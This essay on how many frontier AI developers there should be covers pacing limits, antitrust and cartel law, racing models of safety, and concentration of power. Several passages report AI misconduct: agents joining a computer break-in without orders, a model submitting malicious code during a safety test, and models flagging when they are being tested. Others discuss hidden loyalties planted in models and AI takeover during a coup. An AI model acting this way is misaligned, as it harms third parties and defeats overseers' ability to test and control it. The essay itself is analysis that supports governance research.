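OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If a text has n tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, then

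perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. A limit would forbid developers to go below an agreed perplexity.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

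Kaplan's last objection matters for the number of developers as well as for safety. An effective limit would let every developer with enough money and skill reach the same level and wait there, so more companies would be close to the leader. But if the limit covered only prediction, the leaders could keep outspending their rivals on reinforcement learning, and fixed costs would keep rising.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

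Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a smaller developer that sells models to businesses. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accused the leading companies of using fear to win the right to set everyone else's rules, and called the result "a cartel by another name". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also called the policy the large companies want "cartel-like", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

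Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for American competition law with the Justice Department. He said he was "deeply suspicious" because the companies were asking both for regulations that would keep out challengers and for an exemption from competition law.

In the Cournot example, with S at $800 billion and three developers, each earns $50 billion before fixed costs. If they formed a cartel and restricted output as a monopolist would, they would share $200 billion, or about $67 billion each. If each developer's fixed costs were $50 billion a year, those profits could support a fourth member. A cartel that anyone could join would therefore support more developers than competition does, at customers' expense. To protect its original members, the cartel would also need a barrier to entry, such as a licence that newcomers struggled to obtain.

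The companies reply that they want to cooperate only on safety. Amodei asked the government to mediate or at least enable the cooperation, so the companies would not be setting limits entirely by themselves. Yildirim reports that Lehane did not expect to need an exemption, because airlines already share sensitive safety information under existing law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse", but they too see a place for safety talks if they are structured properly.

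A slowdown cartel might also fail because too few companies would join. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, compares such a cartel to OPEC, the group of oil exporters that limits production, and says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to take part in one. Meta did join the White House accord, but agreeing to an audit is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Any developer that stayed outside a pacing agreement could take customers from those inside it.

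### The three endgames that Altman described

On 19 October 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information that Altman had described three possible endgames for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at an OpenAI staff meeting. Their sources were two people who knew what he had said. The table combines details from Huxiu and from The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

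| Endgame | How it would work | Direct effect on the number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| An international inspectorate | Developers keep competing, but those with sufficiently capable models accept inspections and safety limits, as nuclear sites do | None |
| The "Demis plan" | The main labs merge, or do their frontier research through one organisation that supplies models to participating countries | Falls to one, if all the main labs join |
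| The "Eliezer plan" | One company's self-improving AI makes it rich and powerful enough to deny rivals the chips they need | Falls to one |

Altman favoured the inspectorate, having proposed something similar with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in *Governance of superintelligence* in May 2023. He rejected the last option, saying "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He also told staff that OpenAI had to decide within a year which direction to push for, but must not fall behind competitors while it waited for others to agree.

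The two men support these plans less than the names suggest. Hassabis once proposed an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but his July 2026 proposal was for an American standards body that would leave the labs separate. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 about burning all the world's AI chips to illustrate how drastic an action might have to be to stop others from building dangerous AI, but he said he was not recommending it.

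A merger of the labs would be very hard to arrange. Google is a listed company with many other businesses, Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, and several hyperscalers own parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The owners would have to agree on what each developer is worth and who would run the new organisation. There is no public evidence that Google or Anthropic has agreed to discuss a merger.

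The other route to a single developer is a compounding lead, which requires no agreement. The frequent changes of leader in 2026 show that no company had such a lead yet. If recursive self-improvement created one, an inspectorate would also have to be strong enough to stop the leading company from using it against competitors.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

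If OpenAI kept the promise, the number of leading developers would fall by one, and the remaining project might gain OpenAI's staff and computing power. OpenAI would be withdrawing deliberately, although the move could look like an acqui-hire to outsiders.

The promise is weak evidence that this will happen. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to AGI and cares enough about safety. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as their stated purpose, and its model led the Intelligence Index in November 2026. OpenAI released a competing model the same month. OpenAI also now has investors who paid for a share of its future profits and would have reason to object if it gave up. Altman's October remark about not falling behind is probably a better guide to what OpenAI would do.

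### A government project

A government could also order developers to combine. The best-known description of this is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It is a detailed story with invented companies, meant to show one way very rapid progress might unfold.

China acts first in the story. In mid-2026 its government brings the country's leading AI companies into a collective under a developer called DeepCent, which soon has almost half of China's AI computing power and receives more than 80 per cent of new chips. In one of the story's two endings, the United States slows down to make its AI safer and risks losing its lead over China. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to effectively shut down the projects of five trailing American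 developers and sell most of their computing power to the leader, OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to outbid their rivals and reach a similar combined share by the end of 2028. In *AI 2027*, a government order produces such a share much faster because it removes the competing buyers. The order would also leave only one American frontier developer, whereas the market would probably leave at least two.

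The Chinese part of the story has not happened on schedule. In December 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z AI, Alibaba and Tencent were still training separate models. They could still merge later, especially if a chip shortage makes it harder to supply five developers than one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a firmer prediction in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the American government to start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he did not believe it would leave superintelligence to a startup. He thought officials would act once they grasped how powerful the technology was and how easily foreign spies could steal it. He predicted that the core researchers, a few hundred people, would move to a secure site.

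Aschenbrenner thought the government might work with the developers as it does with defence contractors, and that leading labs might more or less voluntarily merge into the national effort. He did not expect the government to buy them outright. Under contracts like these, the number of developers would depend on the terms, since a government can keep two or three suppliers competing, as the Pentagon often does for aircraft. He had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if investors took his forecast of very rapid progress seriously.

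His deadline has not passed, but the American government's public actions in 2026 suggested that it was not moving toward a merged national project. The September accord relied on companies to supervise themselves, and President Trump resisted tighter regulation. The News International reports that a White House task force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, is working on how companies report security breaches and AI models that behave dangerously. Setting up incident reporting is a much smaller step than merging the developers, though a serious incident could change officials' minds quickly.

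### How merger law treats acqui-hires

Competition authorities could prevent some of these mergers, but they had more difficulty with the acqui-hires of 2024. Critics saw those deals as a way to avoid the review an ordinary takeover would face, according to Fortune (2024). The FTC looked into one of them, Amazon's deal with Adept.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ruled in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, because Microsoft had taken over Inflection's team and know-how. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but had no power over it because Inflection did too little business there.

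The European Commission never reached a decision on the deal. Several national authorities had asked it for a review, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in *Illumina v Commission* that the Commission could not review a merger at the request of countries that lacked the power to review it themselves.

The British ruling suggests that a large company's acqui-hire of a leading developer is unlikely to escape review, at least in Britain. But it also suggests that authorities will let large companies absorb developers that have already fallen behind.

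The American merger guidelines of 2023 produce a similar result. They use the sum of squared market shares, which is the denominator in the formula for the effective number of developers. Officials presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the sum above 0.18 and raises it by more than 0.01. A sum of 0.18 corresponds to an effective number of about 5.6. In the earlier example of five developers with shares of 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the sum is 0.335. A merger of the two smallest would add only 0.005 and avoid the presumption, while a merger between one of the largest and one of the smallest would add 0.04 and trigger it.

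Antitrust law is looser for the purchase of a company that is about to fail. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed this failing-company defence only if the company has almost no chance of surviving and no other buyer is available. If Anthropic ran out of money in a crash, Google would therefore have trouble buying it while Microsoft or Amazon was willing to. The three leading developers would be more likely to stay separate, but Anthropic would belong to a hyperscaler other than Google.

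### Why an agreement to slow down is legally risky

The Sherman Act forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Yildirim, some legal experts think a coordinated pause could count as an agreement to restrict output. Good intentions would not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable.

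A European case comes closer to an agreement on the pace of technology. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, but not Daimler, which had reported the cartel. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be trying to reduce harm, whereas the carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced it. But the decision shows that regulators can treat a shared limit on technical progress as a cartel even when the companies do not fix prices.

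OpenAI's promise to stop competing raises a related legal problem. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a bar exam course provider left the Georgia market and licensed its materials to a rival for a share of the revenue. The Supreme Court held that their agreement not to compete was illegal on its face. OpenAI may legally decide on its own to stop training models, but if it negotiated its exit with Anthropic and transferred its technology as part of the deal, the two companies could face a similar claim.

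Informal government approval would offer little protection from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The White House accord therefore does not make it legally safe for its signatories to agree to limit how fast they develop AI. Congress can grant an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already provides a defence for some government-sponsored voluntary agreements. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026 would create another for cooperation on AI security.

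A standards body carries less risk, as long as its founders don't use it against rivals. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a standards association to keep plastic conduit out of its code. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to exempt the company behind the plan from competition law. If the new AI standards authority wrote tests that only its founders' models could pass, Cohere or an open-weight developer could cite that case.

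Legislation would avoid most of these difficulties, because developers obeying the same legal limit would not be making an agreement with one another. Amodei's November proposal takes this approach. But in September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that getting anything done on AI in the near term would be "challenging".

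## What fewer developers would mean for safety governance

Merger law is based on the assumption that customers benefit when more firms compete. Researchers who study AI disasters have often argued that competition makes AI less safe, because a developer with many close rivals has more reason to skip precautions. If they are right, some of the mergers that competition authorities would block could make AI safer.

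### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

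A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

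se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. It rises with n because a team with many rivals seldom wins, so it has less to lose by making a win riskier.

In two other versions, each team knows its own capability, or all teams know everyone's. With e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No information, µ = 2 | Own capability known, µ = 2 | All capabilities known, µ = 2 | Own capability known, µ = 10 | All capabilities known, µ = 10 |
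|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams mean more risk in every column except the fifth, where skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

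Frontier developers can test one another's released models, so the version in which all capabilities are known is probably the closest to their situation. In that version, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The other teams matter only because a larger field tends to put the top two closer together. Two developers can therefore take fewer precautions than five. If e is 1, two evenly matched teams take none, while a leader that is 0.5 ahead of the closest of four rivals chooses a safety level of 0.5. The exit of a developer in tenth place would therefore not make the leader more careful, and most developers that have exited since 2023 had never led.

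### Models from 2026

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but the lab that finishes early is likelier to win a commercial prize. With N labs, each will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least

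Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early finish improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds. The second grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. The threshold is 5.0 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. If a rule set the same pace for every lab to maximise their joint value, the threshold would be 0.25 per cent.

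| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
| Three labs racing, one of which slows down alone | 0.06% at one lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
| Three labs racing, with 25% of computing power on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 53% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

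The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the comparisons matter more than the absolute risk figures. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk about as much as a fivefold increase in safety research. A shared rule lowers it far more, however many labs there are. If Gan is even roughly right, consolidation would help most by making such a rule easier to agree on.

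Gan assumes that an extra lab adds no hazard of its own if all labs keep the same pace. Without that assumption, each lab may do less research once there are more than three, but total risk still rises with each additional lab in the cases Gan calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects to end up worse off on average. Dziuda explains that a disaster caused by a rival would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

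The same model is relevant to Vipra and Korinek's fear that a few large firms with monopoly profits could afford to build dangerous AI systems sooner. In the model, more money per firm always speeds up development, but below the critical number of firms it can also lower the risk of disaster, because firms spend some of it on safety.

The two models differ on whether one careful developer can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if one developer credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, this is more likely when there are fewer labs, because a small act of restraint slows rivals only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a lab's value, where N is the number of labs. That condition always holds for two labs. For three, the prize has to be more than three times the rest of a lab's value, and for five, more than fifteen times; otherwise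 the rivals speed up.

Two firms may hold back even without any commitment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Both risk disaster whenever the more advanced AI is ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Suppose the firms start level with safety knowledge, and profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both race and 6 per cent if both keep pace with safety knowledge. They do better by holding back if racing carries an effective hazard of more than 4 per cent a year.

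Competition can also make a firm wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to release an AI system early or test it first. They may rush if being first is valuable, especially if their systems are alike. But if private testing is unreliable, each may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release whether the technology is safe.

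More competition should increase spending on preventing some kinds of harm. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, companies that build products on the same AI model compete partly on safety, and invest more in it than they would if they coordinated. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar point about ordinary accidents, where safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it finds that developers neglect catastrophic risks, which are the subject of the models of AI racing and which customers can't observe when they choose an AI model.

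Experiments provide little evidence about how the number of competitors affects safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race in which unsafe development was faster but could leave the winner with nothing. Players took more risks after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind took more than those who were ahead. These findings were exploratory, and the effects the researchers had predicted did not appear. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the game with language models in groups of up to five. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, but some models that could recite the rules lost track of the score.

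Airliner manufacturing is a real industry with two closely matched rivals and a hazardous product. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft found that Boeing had been under heavy financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Having only one major rival evidently did not reduce that pressure enough for Boeing to be careful, though airliners have become much safer over the decades in which the two companies came to dominate the market.

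### Inspection, agreement and delay

Vipra and Korinek note that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. If 60 people are qualified to inspect frontier developers from the inside, a government can send 20 to each of three companies but only six to each of ten. Yildirim reports that three senators were working on a bill that would let the commerce secretary send auditors to test models. Such a programme would also have to divide a limited number of qualified people among the developers.

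Researchers disagree about whether developers should learn what inspectors find. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it is safest for teams not to know each other's progress, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh conclude nearly the opposite, that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, while Armstrong's teams choose only once. Developers release models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests, based on a third model, that verification slows a race for most of its length but makes the final stage less stable.

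Agreements also get harder to reach as the number of parties grows. If each developer has an independent 80 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 51 per cent with three developers and 11 per cent with ten. In June 2026, 51 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 11 per cent chance that every frontier lab would be working with at least one other on safety research at the start of 2030. The question would resolve as no if a single lab worked alone.

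The White House accord of September 2026 shows what several rival companies will accept. Gan points out that it sets no penalties, does not require companies to publish audit results and does not address speed.

Cooperation was much wider in the American nuclear power industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, dozens of utilities that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. They knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Most were also regional monopolies, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to the others. AI developers face the same shared risk of a public backlash, but they can lose customers to one another.

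Fewer developers would also leave fewer copies of the most dangerous model weights to protect. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* lists this smaller "surface area" among the possible benefits of merging the Western projects, along with less racing between them, though the effect on racing with China is unclear. But thieves would then concentrate on the one project left, and it would still have suppliers whose software could let intruders in. In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic said the intruders had not reached its model weights.

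The benefit of delay is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals, and finds little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over time. In Gan's model, a common rule that postponed the end of the takeoff by at most a year would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. A developer with a long lead could delay for some of that time without any agreement, but in November 2026 none of the three leaders had a long lead.

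### The risks of depending on a few developers

If most of the economy runs on one or two models, a single failure can do damage everywhere at once. Vipra and Korinek give the examples of a bias that thousands of products inherit, training data that an attacker has tampered with, and a developer that cuts off its customers. A similar failure occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

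More developers would reduce this danger only if their models failed in different ways. Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to find weaknesses that also existed in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Five developers that train similar models on similar data give less protection than five whose models have different weaknesses. Having several developers still helps when one goes bankrupt or has an outage, since customers can switch to another.

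Regulators may come to depend on the companies they oversee, because those companies employ most of the experts and run the models. The committee that investigated the 737 MAX criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for delegating much of its safety certification to Boeing employees. Because Boeing was the only American maker of large airliners, the agency had few other places to find people who knew such aircraft.

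There are signs of the same closeness in AI. On 4 August 2026, White House officials discussed a framework for reviewing frontier models before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The officials did not plan to publish the framework, and Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. In a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to release it. With several developers involved, outsiders have at least some chance that one will object to rules that favour another.

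Rivals can also check each other's work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published their findings, which would be impossible with only one developer. Vipra and Korinek warn that companies might agree to test each other leniently. Two companies could keep such an agreement more easily than six, so having fewer developers would make this collusion easier as well as making it easier to agree on safety rules.

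Safety researchers have more influence if they can leave for another developer. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. If OpenAI had been the only frontier developer, Leike could still have gone to a university or a government institute, but would probably have lost access to frontier models. Vipra and Korinek expect dominant firms to gain bargaining power over skilled staff, and that power could discourage people from speaking out as well as hold down their pay.

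### The incidents of July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 show how developers respond to failures while they are racing. In one, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face, according to the independent evaluator METR. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute said no harm resulted and published an investigation in October. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

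Both developers acknowledged what had happened, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". But much of the detailed evidence came from METR and the British institute, which are not competitors. Outside investigators could do the same work in an industry with only one developer if it gave them good access. This weakens the argument that safety depends on rivals exposing each other.

Rivalry did have some effect on the response. Amodei used the attack by OpenAI's agents to argue for a slower pace across the industry. A monopolist would have had no competitor with a reason to draw attention to its failure. Amodei's criticism also served Anthropic's interests, although Anthropic had also had an incident.

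The developers did not slow their releases much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched stronger systems in November, as the racing models would predict. But a new release can also fix problems in earlier ones. When the British institute reran its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. They also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

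Models from two competing developers attacked outside targets during security tests in the same month, which suggests that failures are correlated across developers. The incidents cannot show how a smaller industry would have behaved.

### Open-weight followers

An agreement among the leaders does not bind the companies that trail them. In the earlier example, in which the leaders halve their pace, open-weight developers close their 8-point gap in about 14 months and would then set the pace themselves. From then on, the best model in the world would be 8 points below where it would otherwise have been, a delay of about seven months at the frontier's usual pace. The followers' lag therefore limits how much time the leaders can gain, however few leaders there are and however well they cooperate.

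In practice the delay would probably be longer than seven months, because followers that imitate the leaders would slow down too. Even seven months could be valuable if developers spent them on safety research. But once the followers caught up, the most capable model would be one that anyone could download, and its developer could not withdraw it if a serious fault appeared.

Openness has the opposite effect in one of Gan's cases. If every lab published its capability research at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. That condition does not hold today. Open-weight developers publish finished models, often months behind the leaders, and the leaders keep their research private. The leaders can therefore still gain from getting ahead, and competition from open-weight developers gives them a reason not to stop.

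## What fewer developers would mean for the concentration of power

Developers of closed models control who uses their models and what users pay, but a developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights. If only a few companies own the best closed models, they could gain power over prices and customers, public decisions, and the use of force. Preventing some abuses of this power may take more developers than preventing others.

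### Prices, public decisions and force

Developers' power over prices falls quickly as more of them enter the market. In the Cournot formula, n identical developers charge (a − c)/(n + 1) more than c, their running cost per unit, where a is the price at which customers would buy nothing. They keep prices that high by supplying less than customers would buy at cost, which wastes a fraction 1/(n + 1)² of the benefit the market could produce before fixed costs.

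| Developers | Margin compared with a monopolist's | Benefit wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 4 | 40% | 4% |
| 8 | 22% | 1% |

By this measure, four developers are enough to remove most of the waste. But a count of developers can understate market power, because one cloud company may profit from several of them, and a customer who switches developers may still be paying the same cloud company. In early 2025 Microsoft was entitled to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, and outside software could reach OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud, according to AI Now. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that three companies hold about two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity.

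Customers may also find it hard to switch developers. Researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech found that closed models took about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, although open models were often cheaper. Brookings attributes the closed models' lead to applications that depend on one developer's model. When OpenAI changed how software connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced costly changes.

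Developers gain power over public decisions by lobbying, by employing most of the experts, and by running software that officials rely on. Having more developers limits this power only when they disagree. Eight companies that want the same liability law can jointly fund one campaign, while a closed developer and an open-weight developer may cancel out each other's lobbying.

A shortage of arms suppliers has usually raised costs without threatening governments. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that the number of its large aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s. Those five may charge more, but they do not command soldiers. A supplier has more influence when it runs the equipment itself. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. An AI developer could have still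 more influence if its systems replaced soldiers.

Competition among four developers might keep prices reasonable, but it could still be dangerous for the armed forces to buy all their AI from one of them. If only two developers remained, they might overcharge customers for years but still provide some protection against a coup, as long as each could inspect the other's systems.

### How a small group could seize control

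Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Many researchers thought such AI could plausibly exist within five to ten years.

One argument that AI could concentrate power starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems replaced these people and obeyed one leader, that check would disappear. The number of developers has little effect on this step, but it could affect how easily a leader obtains such systems. With eight developers, a president could buy them from any that agreed to build them, whereas a sole developer that refused would be a serious obstacle.

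A plotter inside a developer could use secret loyalties instead. A chief executive who had replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty to the chief executive into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually an army would buy robots that passed its tests but obeyed the chief executive.

This step depends heavily on the number of developers. If one developer is far ahead, nobody else may have the skill to find a loyalty hidden in its models. If several are about equally advanced, a government can use one developer's AI to check another's, and it can divide its military orders among them. Buying drones from four manufacturers would not help if all four had designed them with the same developer's AI.

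The third part of the argument is exclusive access to very capable AI. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. A small group could use them to plan a political campaign, hack military systems or design weapons in secret. The group might not need to defeat a whole army, since plotters have seized countries with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

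Rivals with similar AI could resist, so the number of developers matters here too, but the gaps between them may matter more. Eight developers spread over a year could offer less protection than two a week apart. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

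Access can also become concentrated within a company. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and an executive might demand a version without safeguards. Once AI did the research, fewer employees would need access to the best models. In the extreme case, five independent developers could have only five people with unrestricted access between them.

More developers also means more potential plotters. Suppose that the leaders of each developer have a 2 per cent chance of planting a secret loyalty, and that each rival independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one plot escapes detection is then 2.0 per cent with one developer, 2.8 per cent with two, 2.7 per cent with four and 1.3 per cent with eight. These figures are invented, and they leave out the benefit of dividing military orders among developers, which would make each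 plot less dangerous. Still, adding a second developer may create more risk of a plot than inspection by rivals removes.

All of these plots require AI that reliably obeys the plotter. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without orders, so a plotter would have had little reason to trust them to carry out a coup. An ambitious person might still attempt one. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that an attempted coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power. The plotter would have to give the AI control over the use of force and could not easily use people to restrain it.

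### A single Western project

Davidson and Hadshar analysed the most extreme form of consolidation, a single project, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, first published in December 2024. Such a project could come from merging the Western developers or closing all but one of them.

A single Western project would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. The West would also lose some useful rivalry, since competing developers have reasons to publish safety research and expose one another's faults.

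The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power might extend the United States' lead and give it more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, stealing more technology or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it hard to pause when safety required it.

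A single project would attract thieves, but it could have the government's best protection against them. Some weaknesses increase with the number of organisations, since each has its own security system that could fail. Others increase with the number of employees and buildings, so a large enough project could have more of them than several small ones. Davidson and Hadshar also thought the government could protect several developers if it chose to.

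They expected the clearest harm of a single project to come from concentrated power. The project would have no Western rival able to expose misconduct and no commercial pressure to sell its best models. It would probably also work more closely with the government, because the president and other officials have limited time to divide among projects. Rules could require it to share its models and forbid it to lobby, but unlike competition, they would work only as long as governments kept them and the project obeyed them.

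Davidson and Hadshar concluded that it was "very unclear" whether a single project would be good or bad, but guessed that it would probably do more harm than good. They did not think economies of scale made a single project inevitable, since two projects can cover their costs if revenue is more than twice the cost of training. That threshold is slightly too low, because two competitors would also charge less. In the Cournot example, a second developer can break even only if a monopolist would earn at least 2.25 times its fixed costs.

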